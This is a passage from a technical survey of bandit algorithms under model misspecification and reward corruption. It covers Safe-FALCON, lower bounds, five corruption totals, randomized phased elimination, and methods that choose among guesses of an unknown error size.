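The second paper by Krishnamurthy and colleagues removes the random rounds, the convexity assumption and the need to know the error. Its algorithm, Safe-FALCON, runs FALCON+ but returns to an earlier policy if a test of the accumulated rewards indicates that misspecification is causing harm. For linear models, its regret is of order

√(KTd) + √(KB)·T,

up to logarithms.

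The factor √K comes from the ratio between two distributions of actions. Suppose a fitted model has a mean squared error of m under the learner's current action probabilities p. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the model's estimate of the average reward of any policy π is wrong by at most √(Vm), where V is the average of 1/p(π(x)|x) over contexts. V is large if the learner rarely takes the actions that π would take. When actions are drawn from p itself, the average of 1/p is the sum of p(a) · 1/p(a) over the K actions, which is K, so the typical error is at most √(Km).

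The squared error m is at most B plus an estimation error that shrinks as data accumulate. While the estimation error is larger than B, misspecification has little effect, and the regret per round falls as it would under realizability. When the estimation error reaches B, the regret per round is of order √(KB), and the exploration parameter γ is of order √(K/B), which has the same form as SquareCB's cap of √K/ε_T. If the learner keeps reducing exploration after the estimation error falls below B, the theory no longer guarantees improvement, and on the step function FALCON+ gets worse.

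For θ = 0.001, √(KB) is about 0.04, compared with 0.076 for Epsilon-FALCON. If B equals Kb, the guarantee for Epsilon-FALCON is √(KB) raised to the power 4/5, which is larger than √(KB) whenever √(KB) is below 1. But the proof for Safe-FALCON multiplies √(KB) by about 20, so its bound on the loss for θ = 0.001 is more than 0.8 per round. This is worse than the 0.45 from the naive refit, even though b is only 0.0004. The theorem shows how regret depends on K and B, but its bound is too large to be useful for this problem.

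### The matching lower bound

Krishnamurthy and colleagues also prove that many algorithms can't achieve regret below √(KB)·T, up to a constant. In their example, the contexts fall into K equally likely groups. Action a has a noiseless reward of α in group a and 0 in all the others. F contains only functions that ignore the context and predict one constant for each action.

The best constant for each action is its average reward, α/K. Its mean squared error is α²(K − 1)/K², whichever action the learner takes, so this is the value of B. An algorithm that depends on the context only through predictions from F can't distinguish the groups. It takes the right action with probability 1/K and loses

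α(1 − 1/K) = √((K − 1)B)

on average in every round. For K = 10 and B = 0.01, α is 1/3 and the loss is 0.3 per round, three times √B.

The bound covers every algorithm that, in at least a constant fraction of rounds, chooses its action probabilities from the predictions of a function in F, or from a random mixture of such functions. This includes SquareCB, FALCON+, Safe-FALCON, greedy algorithms with or without uniformly random actions, and Thompson sampling with a parametric model. The theorem doesn't formally cover algorithms with confidence bounds, such as LinUCB, because their bonuses can depend on the context in other ways. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note only informally that these algorithms become greedy in the long run.

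The algorithms in this example do badly because they don't use information they have. Learning the best actions isn't difficult here, unlike in the search for a hidden reward. A learner that kept separate averages for each group would soon find the best action in each one and have sublinear regret. The result therefore shows that the regret is unavoidable for algorithms that rely entirely on F, but not for all algorithms.

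The factor √K also depends on the definition of the error. In this example, the constant α/2 is wrong by α/2 at every action, so the average error is α/2, and the loss of α(1 − 1/K) is less than twice that for any K. The example therefore proves that √(KB) is the right order for B, but it doesn't show that SquareCB's factor of √K is necessary if misspecification means the average error.

### Several decisions in a row

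In reinforcement learning, an action also affects which states come next, so changing the policy shifts the distribution of states as well as actions. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) distinguishes between a globally bounded error, which must be small at every state and action, and a locally bounded error ζ, which must be small only on average over the states and actions that a policy reaches and so can be large at particular states. For N episodes of H steps each and a class of complexity d, the paper obtains regret of order √N + ζN, multiplied by a polynomial in d and H. Its algorithms widen the usual confidence sets to allow for the model's error. The optimistic value may still be too low at some states, so the proof shows only that it is nearly high enough on average over the states that the optimal policy would visit. A further version achieves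 the same order without knowing ζ. Earlier methods that estimate the value of each policy from fresh runs could also tolerate local errors, but the best of them needed on the order of 1/δ³ samples to reach an accuracy of δ, compared with 1/δ² here.

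## Error added up over rounds: corruption measures

The squared error measures how wrong a model is on average under some distribution of contexts and actions. One can also add up the errors over the rounds, which suits a model that is usually right but occasionally badly wrong. A farmer's yield curve, for example, may fit ordinary seasons but fail in a flood. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) compares five such totals for linear models with a fixed action set.

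The totals come from research on corrupted rewards, where an adversary tampers with the rewards that the learner observes. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, give click fraud and fake ratings as examples. If a stands for an action's feature vector, the learner observes

rₜ = θᵀaₜ + εₜ(aₜ) + noise,

where θ is a fixed coefficient vector and εₜ(a) is the error at action a in round t. This equation also describes a misspecified model, with εₜ(a) as the difference between the true mean reward and the linear prediction. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so an algorithm that tolerates corrupted rewards also tolerates a wrong model.

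Corruption and misspecification differ in what counts as a loss. A fake click is worth nothing to a website, so Liu and colleagues measure regret under corruption by the linear part θᵀa alone. Under misspecification, the error is part of the real reward, so it counts toward regret.

### Five totals and their order

Let Mₜ be the largest absolute error at any action in round t, and Pₜ the absolute error at the action the learner takes. For example, suppose the model is wrong by 0.1 at every action in 100 of 10,000 rounds and exact in the rest.

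| Total | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| C_ms | T · maxₜ Mₜ | 1,000 |
| C_sq,∞ | √(T Σₜ Mₜ²) | 100 |
| C_sq | √(T Σₜ Pₜ²) | 100 |
| C_∞ | Σₜ Mₜ | 10 |
| C | Σₜ Pₜ | 10 |

If θ is the best coefficient vector under the definition in question, the first total, C_ms, is the uniform error times T, and the second, C_sq,∞, is the average error ε_T times T. The last two totals add up the errors.

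The totals satisfy C ≤ C_∞ ≤ C_sq,∞ ≤ C_ms and C ≤ C_sq ≤ C_sq,∞. The error at the chosen action can't exceed the largest error in that round. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a plain sum can't exceed the corresponding root-mean-square total. The sum equals that total only if the error has the same size in every round.

Either C_∞ or C_sq can be larger. In the example, C_sq is ten times C_∞, because squaring gives more weight to errors concentrated in a few rounds. But if the errors in the 100 bad rounds affected only actions the learner did not take, C_sq would be 0 and C_∞ would still be 10.

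For the first four totals, the best regret bounds for a fixed action set have the form d√T plus √d times the total, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 25, the exploration term, d√T, is 2,500. The model-error term is 5,000 under C_ms, 500 under either root-mean-square total and 50 under C_∞. Model error therefore seems to add twice as much regret as exploration under C_ms, which is based on the largest error, but only 2% as much under C_∞.

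The bound in terms of C_∞ also holds, up to a constant factor, for regret measured by the full reward. In each round, the errors can raise the best available reward by at most Mₜ and lower the chosen action's reward by at most Pₜ. Including the errors in the reward therefore adds at most C_∞ + C ≤ 2C_∞ to the regret.

### Why errors at the chosen actions cost more

Liu and colleagues prove that a single algorithm, given the relevant total as an input, can achieve regret of order

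d√T + min(√d · C_∞, d · C),

up to logarithms, and that neither penalty can be smaller in the worst case. For C_∞, this follows from the hidden-reward example of Lattimore and colleagues. Spreading a total of C_∞ evenly over the rounds gives a uniform error of C_∞/T, and the lower bound of order ε√d·T becomes √d · C_∞.

The factor multiplying C is d instead of √d. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) shows why with an example. There are d actions whose feature vectors are the d basis vectors, so taking one action gives no information about the others. One action has a reward of 1, the others have 0, and there is no noise. Whenever the learner takes the good action, the adversary uses one unit of its budget C to lower the observed reward to 0. The learner therefore sees only zeros until it has taken the good action more than C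 times.

With d = 25 and C = 10, the learner can take at most 12 actions at least ten times each in the first 125 rounds. Any of the other 13 may still be the good one, and if so, the learner has taken it at most nine times and lost at least 116. In general, the loss is of order dC, even if the learner knows C.

This deception adds little to C only because C ignores errors at actions the learner doesn't take. An adversary that has to choose its errors before a randomized learner acts must put an error of −1 on the good action in every round. Over 125 rounds, this adds 125 to C_∞ but less than 10 to C.

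Many papers express the same difference through what the adversary knows. A strong adversary chooses the error after seeing the learner's action, while a weak one chooses it before. Liu and colleagues show that a guarantee against a strong adversary is equivalent to one in terms of C, and a guarantee against a weak adversary to one in terms of C_∞. A strong adversary could list in advance the error it would choose for each possible action, and C then counts only the error for the action the learner takes.

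The factors d and √d also appear in the analysis of least squares. Suppose the learner draws its actions from an optimal design with matrix G for m rounds. An error at action a then shifts the prediction for action b by bᵀG⁻¹a/m times the error. This multiplier can be as large as d/m, but its root mean square over the design is at most √d/m. If the errors don't depend on the learner's draw, the expected shift averages the multiplier over the design and is at most √d · C_∞/m. Errors that depend on the draw can all fall on the actions with the largest multiplier, and the shift can then reach dC/m.

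The bound in terms of C is better if the learner rarely encounters the errors. With d = 25, it is better when C is less than a fifth of C_∞.

### Randomized phased elimination

The algorithm that achieves both bounds is a version of phased elimination that draws an action at random from the optimal design in every round. It takes as input Z = √d · C_∞ or Z = dC, and a probability δ with which the guarantee may fail. The first phase has d log(KT/δ) rounds, and each later phase is twice as long as the one before. After a phase with m rounds, the algorithm eliminates every action whose predicted reward is more than

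8√(d log(KT/δ)/m) + 2Z/m

below the highest prediction.

The first part of the threshold allows for noise and the second for model error. The second part uses the total error over all rounds in every phase, because all the errors might fall in that phase. With high probability, the best action under θ is therefore never eliminated.

An action that survives a phase of m rounds is worse than the best action by at most a constant times the threshold. So in the next phase of 2m rounds, the learner loses at most order √(dm log(KT/δ)) to noise and order Z to model error. The noise terms grow geometrically from phase to phase, so they add up to order √(dT log(KT/δ)). The error terms add up to Z log T because there are about log T phases. If the action set is very large or infinite, the learner can instead use a finite grid of about T^d actions, which gives the rate d√T.

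The constants are too large for a short experiment. With d = 25, a thousand actions, 10,000 rounds and δ = 1%, the threshold is still above 2.8 after the fourth phase, the last that fits. True rewards lie between −1 and 1, so they differ by at most 2, and the algorithm would probably eliminate nothing. The penalty of 50 in the example therefore illustrates how the bounds scale but doesn't predict how much this algorithm would lose in 10,000 rounds.

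### Why a fixed schedule fails

The phased elimination algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues takes each action in the design a prescribed number of times. Liu and colleagues prove that the C_∞ bound requires replacing this schedule with random draws, because every deterministic algorithm has worst-case regret of order at least d√T + d · C_∞.

The proof modifies the basis-vector example. An adversary that knows a deterministic algorithm can work out its next action from the past rewards. The adversary can then set the error to zero at all other actions without changing anything the learner sees. This makes C_∞ equal to C, so the lower bound of order dC also holds with C_∞ in place of C.

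Suppose there are 25 basis-vector actions and a phase has 2,500 rounds, so each action gets 100 of them. An adversary with a C_∞ budget of 10 wants to make one action look worse. If it knows the schedule, it can place an error of −1 in ten of that action's rounds, which lowers the action's average reward by 0.1. If the learner draws its actions at random, the adversary can't know which rounds will use the action, so each error has a 1 in 25 chance of taking effect. On average, 0.4 of the ten errors take effect, and the action's estimated reward falls by 0.004. With other features, errors at many actions can combine to shift one prediction, but the expected shift is still at most √d · C_∞/m = 0.02.

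The lower bound also covers optimistic algorithms such as LinUCB if they break ties by a fixed rule. Liu and colleagues show that an existing deterministic algorithm achieves regret of d√T + √d · C_sq, up to logarithms. This is consistent with the lower bound because C_sq is large in the difficult example. Ten errors of size 1 in 10,000 rounds give a C_sq of about 316 and a penalty √d · C_sq of about 1,580, well above dC = 250.

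Bogunovic and colleagues had earlier used a schedule to obtain a penalty of d^(3/2) · C. Their algorithm takes each action in the design a minimum number of times per phase, so that the adversary can't distort an action's average reward with only a few errors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the penalty for d = 25 and C = 10 is 1,250, compared with 250 for the random design.

Errors from a misspecified model are usually less harmful than those an adversary would choose. If the reward function and action set are fixed, the errors are the same in every round and can't follow a schedule, so scheduled phased elimination already has the factor √d without random draws. Random draws help when errors vary over time and might coincide with the schedule, for example if a website tests certain articles only at weekends, when its visitors behave differently.

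### Action sets that change

For changing action sets, where elimination doesn't work, He and colleagues achieved the optimal rate d√T + dC in 2022, as *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) notes. Their optimistic algorithm gives less weight to observations of actions whose rewards are still uncertain.

The best possible factor for C_∞ is still unknown in this case. The same algorithm guarantees a penalty of d · C_∞, because C is at most C_∞, but the best known lower bound is √d · C_∞. If the contexts come independently from one distribution, Hanna and colleagues' reduction to a fixed action set gives a penalty of d^(3/2) · C_∞. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* extends this guarantee to contexts that follow a Markov chain.

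### Coefficients that change

In an adversarial linear bandit, the coefficient vector θₜ can change arbitrarily from round to round. Regret is then measured against a different benchmark, the single action with the highest total reward in hindsight. An error that is linear in the features only changes θₜ. *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (Zhao and Tan, 2026) lists several algorithms whose regret against this benchmark is of order √T, up to logarithms, however large these errors are in total. Errors that are not linear in the features need separate treatment.

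Corruption is difficult for adversarial bandit algorithms to handle because they give more weight to the rewards of rarely chosen actions. If the learner takes an action with probability 1%, a single error of size 1 can shift that action's estimated reward by 100. If the adversary must commit to the error in advance, it takes effect only 1% of the time, so the average shift is 1. A strong adversary can wait until the learner takes the action, so each unit of its budget can shift the estimate by the full 100.

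Liu and colleagues obtained regret of order d√T + √d · C_∞ for this problem, the same as with fixed coefficients. In terms of C, their bound was √(d³T) + dC, up to logarithms. For d = 25 and T = 10,000, the √(d³T) term is 12,500, which is more than the number of rounds.

Di and Gu have since reduced the bound to d√T + dC, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. Their algorithm limits how far any single observation can shift an action's estimated reward, whichever action the learner took. The limit for each action never decreases, and actions with a high limit get a bonus that compensates for the possible errors. For a continuous action set, the method needs a grid of size exponential in d, so no efficient algorithm with this rate is known yet for that case.

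### When the total is sublinear

When d is fixed and regret is measured by the linear part of the reward, the worst-case regret is sublinear exactly when the smaller of √d · C_∞ and dC grows more slowly than T. Whether a guarantee meets this condition can depend on which total it uses. Suppose d = 25 and the error is 0.1 at every action in √T of the rounds and zero in the others. The penalties are then as follows.

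| Rounds | Bad rounds | Exploration, d√T | Penalty from C_ms | Penalty from C_sq,∞ | Penalty from C_∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 25,000 | 500,000 | 15,800 | 500 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 250,000 | 50,000,000 | 500,000 | 5,000 |

The penalty from C_ms is linear in T. The penalty from C_sq,∞ grows like T^(3/4), so it is sublinear but eventually exceeds the regret from exploration. The penalty from C_∞ is 2% of the regret from exploration at every horizon.

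This advantage disappears if the model has the same error ε at every action in every round. All five totals then equal εT, and the guarantee is linear in T whichever total the learner uses.

C can still be sublinear if the model is permanently wrong only at actions that the learner soon stops taking. With a misspecified model, however, a small C does not guarantee a small loss of real reward. Suppose the model predicts 0 everywhere, and every action has a reward of 0 except one, which has a reward of 0.5. A learner that never takes this action has C = 0 and no regret when regret is measured on the linear part of the reward, yet it loses 0.5 of real reward in every round. A bound in terms of C therefore limits the real loss only if the model is also accurate at the best action, as it is when the error shrinks with the suboptimality gap.

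## Algorithms that do not know the size of the error

Most of the algorithms described so far require the size of the model error as an input. SquareCB uses it to cap its exploration parameter γ, the repaired LinUCB to widen its bonuses, and Epsilon-FALCON to choose the share of random actions. Phased elimination works without this input, but only if the same actions recur.

### Why the learner cannot measure the error

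Foster and colleagues point out that neither the uniform error nor the average error appears possible to estimate without knowing μ. One obstacle is that the learner sees only the rewards of the actions it takes. In the hidden-reward example, a learner that has not yet tried a\* has seen only zeros, as it would have if every reward were zero and the model were exact.

Noise can also hide the error, even for a single action. Suppose a model predicts a click-through rate of 50% for every visitor, and half of the visitors do click. The model may be exactly right, or half of the visitors may be certain to click and the rest certain not to, in a pattern too irregular for any model to capture. If no context occurs twice, the data look like a series of fair coin flips either way, but the error is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

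Tests such as the linearity test in RLB can detect some model errors from data, but passing one doesn't prove that the model is accurate.

Not knowing the size of the error is a serious problem for a learner that has to certify its answer. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) studies the task of finding every action whose reward is within a given distance of the best. If the learner knows an upper bound L on the uniform error, it can widen its confidence intervals by L√d. The paper concludes that without such a bound, the features can't help at all. Low regret is a less demanding goal, because the learner never has to prove that an action is good. Its regret is allowed to grow with the error ε, even if the learner never finds out what ε is.

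### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose the version of SquareCB for actions with d features caps γ at √d/ε′, where ε′ is a guess at the average error ε_T. Ignoring constants, exploration then adds regret of d/γ = ε′√d per round, and the model's error adds γε_T² = √d · ε_T²/ε′. For ε_T = 0.05, these two amounts are as follows.

| Guess ε′ | Exploration, per round | Model error, per round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
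| 0.5 | 0.5√d | 0.005√d | 0.505√d |
| 0.1 | 0.1√d | 0.025√d | 0.125√d |
| 0.05 | 0.05√d | 0.05√d | 0.1√d |
| 0.025 | 0.025√d | 0.1√d | 0.125√d |
| 0.005 | 0.005√d | 0.5√d | 0.505√d |

Overestimating the size of the model error by a factor of ten increases regret as much as underestimating it by a factor of ten. If the guess is too high, the learner explores far more than it needs to, and if it is too low, the learner relies on a model that is often wrong.

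The same choice arises for LinUCB. *Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* widens the confidence ellipsoid from about √d to √d + ε√t after t rounds. With d = 20, a guess of ε = 0.05 and a million rounds, this makes the ellipsoid about 12 times as wide. If the model is exact, the extra exploration is wasted.

The table also shows that a rough guess of the model error is enough, since a guess that is off by a factor of two raises the regret by only 25%. About log T guesses, each a constant factor smaller than the last, therefore cover every model error large enough to matter. Although the learner can't tell which guess is closest to the true error, it can observe how much reward each one earns.

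### A master algorithm that chooses among guesses

Foster and colleagues run one copy of SquareCB for each guess at the size of the error. The guesses are e⁻¹, e⁻², e⁻³ and so on, which makes 13 copies for a million rounds. A master algorithm chooses among the copies, treating them as the actions of an ordinary bandit problem. This way of combining algorithms comes from CORRAL, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2017.

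1. The master draws a copy at random, according to probabilities that depend on past rewards.
2. The chosen copy receives the context and the probability q with which the master chose it.
3. The copy chooses an action, observes the reward and updates its regression oracle, giving the observation a weight proportional to 1/q.
4. The master uses the same reward to update its probabilities.

The best copy may perform badly at first. The master then rarely chooses it, so the copy gets little data, improves slowly, and keeps looking bad.

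To see how much this can cost, suppose the master chooses a copy with the same probability q in every round. The copy runs for about qT rounds. Its exploration regret is of order √(dR·qT), where R is the oracle's error bound, and its regret from model error is of order ε_T√d·qT. The analysis has to scale these losses up to all T rounds, so it divides them by q:

√(dRT)/√q + ε_T√d·T.

With q = 1%, the exploration term is ten times as large as it is for a copy that runs in every round. The misspecification term doesn't change, because it is proportional to the number of rounds.

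CORRAL-type masters can cancel the factor 1/√q. CORRAL itself does this by reacting more strongly to the rewards of a copy once that copy's probability has become small. As a result, the master's regret relative to any copy has an upper bound that includes a negative term, and this term grows as the copy's smallest probability falls. Foster and colleagues designed a simpler master whose negative term is exactly as large as the extra exploration regret. Adding the two bounds gives a regret of order

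√(dTR log T) + ε_T√d·T,

or d√T log T + ε_T√d·T for linear models.

The master can cancel a term only if the term's size is known. Here it is known, because √(dRT) is the same for every copy and doesn't depend on ε_T. In many other selection problems, the unknown quantity multiplies the exploration term. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) rejects the original CORRAL because the regret bounds of its candidate algorithms are multiplied by the unknown corruption C. Foster and colleagues describe misspecification as an exception to the rule that this kind of aggregation requires knowing the best achievable regret in advance.

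Their result settled whether a learner can get the optimal bound with changing action sets and an unknown error, which Lattimore and colleagues had left open. The contexts and action sets may follow any sequence that doesn't depend on the learner's choices. Only the chosen copy calls its oracle in each round, so the computation per round hardly increases. *Symmetric Linear Bandits with Hidden Symmetry* (2024) later used the same method, with guesses of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, for linear models with an unknown symmetry.

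### Using ordinary algorithms as copies

SquareCB needs some changes to work under this master, including the weighted observations and a lower γ for copies that the master has rarely chosen. At about the same time, *Model Selection in Contextual Stochastic Bandit Problems* (Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues, 2020) showed how to combine almost any bandit algorithms without modifying them, provided the contexts are drawn independently from one distribution.

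The method adds a "smoothing" step. A regret bound limits the total loss over many rounds, but the algorithm can still have a bad policy at any given moment. If the master stops choosing the algorithm at that point, the bad policy stays in place for a long time. After each ordinary step, the smoothed algorithm therefore takes a second step with a policy drawn at random from those it has used so far. If the total regret over s steps is at most U(s), the expected regret of the random policy is at most about U(s)/s, which falls as s grows. This requires the learner to store all the old policies.

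With copies of the repaired LinUCB, this gives a regret of order d√T + ε√d·T, up to logarithms, without knowing the uniform error ε. For a fixed set of K actions, the master can also choose between a linear algorithm and UCB, which ignores the features. If √K is greater than d, the regret is at most of order

min( (K/d)√T, d√T + ε√d·T ).

With K = 1000, d = 20 and a million rounds, (K/d)√T is 50,000, compared with about 32,000 for UCB alone. The difference comes from not knowing whether the features are useful. It is unavoidable in general, because for any algorithm, the product of its regrets on some linear problem and some unstructured problem is at least about KT/e². An algorithm with regret d√T on all linear problems must therefore have regret of order (K/d)√T on some unstructured problem. The guarantee for RLB, which seems to do better, covers only deviations from linearity that are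 large enough for its test to detect.

### Balancing and eliminating candidates

A master can also use the regret bounds themselves to decide which guesses are wrong. Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020), in *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*, give each candidate algorithm i a claimed bound Uᵢ(n) on its regret after n rounds of its own. For LinUCB with a guess εᵢ, the claim is of order

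Uᵢ(n) = d√n + εᵢ√d·n,

or n if that is smaller. The claim holds if εᵢ is at least the true error, but may be false otherwise. Each round has three steps.

1. The master runs the remaining candidate whose claimed regret so far, Uᵢ(nᵢ), is smallest.
2. For each candidate, it computes the average reward plus Uᵢ(nᵢ)/nᵢ plus an allowance for noise. If the claim is true, this is an upper bound on the best possible average reward.
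3. It eliminates the candidate if this upper bound is below another candidate's average reward minus an allowance for noise.

For example, suppose one candidate has an average reward of 0.40 and a regret bound of 0.01 per round, while another has an average reward of 0.55. With noise allowances of 0.02, if the first candidate's bound is correct, no policy can earn more than 0.43 on average. The second candidate's results show that at least 0.53 is possible, so the first candidate's bound must be false.

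With high probability, a candidate with a true claim remains because its upper bound is at least the achievable reward. A candidate with a false claim may also remain, but only while its rewards are nearly as high as the claim implies. If the first candidate had averaged a reward of 0.51, its upper bound would have been 0.54 and it would have remained, adding little regret.

The first step keeps the claimed regrets of all remaining candidates roughly equal. Once the linear terms dominate, a candidate with a guess of 0.01 therefore runs about four times as often as one with a guess of 0.04. If all M claims were true, the total regret would be at most about M times the smallest claim. Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues prove that this remains nearly true when some claims are false. Up to logarithms, the regret is of order

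M(d√T + ε√d·T) + Md².

For d = 20 and a million rounds, seven candidates are enough, with guesses of the error ranging from 0.22 down to 0.0035. The largest guess is high enough that the regret bound based on it always holds, and the smallest adds no more regret than exploration does.

The candidates don't need weighted observations or smoothing, and the master doesn't have to store old policies. The method also works in reinforcement learning, where the approach of Foster and colleagues would require algorithms that did not yet exist.

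But comparing average rewards is fair only if the candidates face similar contexts. If the contexts arrive in an arbitrary sequence, one candidate might run only when every available action is bad. For such sequences, the paper has a second version in which the master chooses candidates at random. In every round, each candidate also reports a lower bound on the reward of the action it would take, even if the master runs a different one. The test compares these bounds with the rewards over the same rounds. The paper works this out for an unknown number of relevant features and states, without giving a proof, that it extends to an unknown error.

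### Safe-FALCON

Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a single algorithm instead of several. Safe-FALCON adds three steps to FALCON+.

1. At the end of each epoch, it computes a lower estimate of the average reward of that epoch's policy, which is the observed average minus an allowance for noise. It remembers the highest such estimate, l, and the policy that achieved it.
2. From the second epoch on, it tests the total reward after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on rounds of each epoch, and again at the end.
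3. If the total is too low, it switches to the remembered policy and uses it in all later rounds.

In round t, the total reward is too low if it is less than

Lₜ = t·l − τ₁ − Nₜ − 20.3√K · Σᵢ √ξᵢ.

The first term is what the learner would have earned at a rate of l per round. The other terms are the losses that can occur even if the model is exact. τ₁ is the length of the first epoch, and Nₜ is an allowance for noise of order √t, up to logarithms. The sum runs over the rounds after the first epoch, and ξᵢ is a known bound on the estimation error of the model used in round i. The test therefore fires only if reward has fallen short by more than noise and ordinary learning can explain.

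With high probability, the test doesn't fire while the algorithm is still improving. While ξ is at least the squared error B, a fitted model's mean squared error is at most B + ξ ≤ 2ξ. This is twice what the theory allows under realizability, and Safe-FALCON compensates by reducing γ by a factor of about √2. The regret so far is then at most τ₁ plus the last term of the formula. Since l is a lower estimate for a policy the learner used, it is also below the best policy's reward, so the total reward must be above Lₜ. If the model is exact, B is zero and this argument covers every epoch.

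The test may also trigger late or not at all. But by the time ξ has fallen below B, the remembered policy and l are both within order √(KB) of the best, so the average regret can't be much larger than √(KB) as long as the total reward stays above Lₜ. Testing after 1, 2, 4 and 8 rounds of an epoch limits the regret that builds up between tests, because the number of rounds in the epoch at most doubles before the next test.

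The constants make the test slow. Suppose there are two actions and the estimation error ξ is 6/n after n rounds. In the step-function example, where B is 1/16, ξ falls below B after about 100 rounds. But even a version of the test that uses only the current epoch must allow for a loss of about 70/√n per round, where n is now the length of the previous epoch. A learner that always takes action 1 loses 0.25 per round, and the allowance stays above this until n is about 79,000.

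Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated Safe-FALCON 50 times on the step function, using both the test of total reward and the test of the current epoch. It detected the problem after epoch 12, which starts at round 4,096. Each run then switched to a fixed policy, so its regret per round was constant. Unlike with FALCON+, average regret did not rise again in later epochs.

After the switch, the learner no longer updates its model, so it can't improve on the remembered policy, however many rounds remain. That policy still chooses some actions at random, because it comes from an epoch in which the algorithm was exploring, but the learner doesn't use what it observes. The learner also can't reverse a switch caused by a false alarm. False alarms are unlikely when the model is exact, but after one, regret grows linearly, whereas FALCON+ would have kept improving. Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest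 developing algorithms that continue to experiment after the switch.

### A parameter-free linear algorithm

Takemura, Ito and colleagues (2021), in *A Parameter-Free Algorithm for Misspecified Linear Contextual Bandits*, give an algorithm specifically for linear models, with K feature vectors to choose from in each round. It doesn't take the uniform error ε as an input, and its regret is of order

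√(dT log K) + ε√d·T,

up to logarithms in d and T. With 100 features and 1,000 actions, the exploration term is about 26√T, compared with 100√T for the usual rate d√T.

This was the first regret bound that holds with high probability when ε is unknown. Foster and colleagues bound only the expected regret. An expected regret of 10,000 over a million rounds could mean a loss of 10,000 in every run, or no loss in 99% of runs and a loss of 1 per round in the rest. A high-probability bound limits how often such bad runs can occur.

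### How the methods compare

| Method | Contexts | What it needs | Error | Extra cost of not knowing the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORRAL-type master (Foster and colleagues) | Any sequence fixed in advance | Online oracle | Average error ε_T | √log T on exploration |
| Smoothing and CORRAL (Pacchiano, Rao and colleagues) | Random | Copies of the repaired LinUCB | Uniform error ε | Logarithmic factors |
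| Balancing and elimination (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues) | Random, with an extension to arbitrary sequences | Copies of the repaired LinUCB | Uniform error ε | A factor of about log T on both terms |
| Safe-FALCON (Krishnamurthy and colleagues) | Random | Offline oracle with a known estimation rate | Squared error B | No extra logarithm, but learning may stop |
| Parameter-free algorithm (Takemura and colleagues) | Feature vectors in each round | A linear model | Uniform error ε | Logarithmic factors |

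Over a long horizon the misspecification term dominates, so an extra logarithm does more harm on that term than on the exploration term. The √log T in the bound of Foster and colleagues multiplies the exploration term and does little harm. The factor M = 7 in the balancing example multiplies both terms. In the bound of Hanna and colleagues for random contexts and an unknown ε, a factor of log T, about 14 for a million rounds, multiplies the misspecification term.

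Safe-FALCON's definition of error gives it an advantage in theory. Since B is at most the square of the average error, Safe-FALCON's penalty of √(KB)·T is never of a higher order than the ε_T√K·T penalty of a CORRAL-type master with K separate actions, and it can be much smaller. But the large constant in Safe-FALCON's bound can easily outweigh this advantage. A website with an arbitrary or changing stream of visitors also can't rely on Safe-FALCON's guarantee, because the policy the algorithm has stored may have been good only for earlier visitors.

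## Error that shrinks near the best action

An algorithm that doesn't know the size of the model's error can do almost as well as one that does, but in the worst case both have linear regret if the error stays above zero. Getting sublinear regret from a permanently wrong model requires restricting where the model can be wrong. In *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, Liu, Yin and Wang do this by limiting the error at each action relative to that action's suboptimality gap. The model must then be accurate for good actions but can have large errors for very bad ones.

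They study a fixed action set. Let μ\* be the highest mean reward of any action, and let gap(a) = μ\* − μ(a). The gap-adjusted error of a function f is the smallest number ρ for which

|f(a) − μ(a)| ≤ ρ · gap(a) for every action a.

This ρ is a single number, unrelated to the experimental designs denoted by ρ earlier. The theory assumes that some f in F has ρ below 1, and ρ = 0 is realizability. With ρ = 0.1, the model may be wrong by up to 0.05 about an action that is 0.5 worse than the best, but only by up to 0.001 about one that is 0.01 worse. At the best action the gap is zero, so the model must be exactly right.

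### An example with ρ = 0.7

In the paper's example, each action is a number x, and the best action is x = 2, with a reward of 2. The linear function is f(x) = 0.75x + 0.5, and ρ is 0.7. At x = 1 the true reward is 0, so the gap is 2 and the condition allows any prediction between −1.4 and 1.4. f predicts 1.25, which is a poor estimate but within this range. At x = 2 the range shrinks to the single value 2, which f predicts correctly.

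For a fixed f, the condition also implies that the true gap of an action lies between (μ\* − f(a))/(1 + ρ) and (μ\* − f(a))/(1 − ρ), where μ\* − f(a) is the action's predicted gap.

| x | Prediction f(x) | Predicted gap | Smallest possible true gap | Largest possible true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 2.5 |
| 1.9 | 1.925 | 0.075 | 0.044 | 0.25 |
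| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model always ranks the best action first, but it can rank the inferior actions in the wrong order. It predicts that x = 1 is better than x = 0, but the true gaps could be 2.5 for x = 1 and 0.88 for x = 0, which would make x = 0 better.

### What the condition preserves

The proof of this takes two lines. At a best action a\*, the gap is zero, so f(a\*) = μ\*. At any other action,

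f(a) ≤ μ(a) + ρ · gap(a) = μ\* − (1 − ρ) · gap(a) < μ\*.

So f and μ have the same maximum value and reach it at the same actions. A learner that knew f would have no regret, whereas under a uniform error of ε it could lose up to 2ε per round.

The condition rules out the two-action example in which OFUL takes the wrong action forever. The actions have features 1 and 2 and rewards −1 and −0.5, respectively. A linear model that is exact at the second action has the coefficient −0.25, so it predicts −0.25 for the first. That prediction is wrong by 0.75, which is 1.5 times the gap of 0.5 between the rewards.

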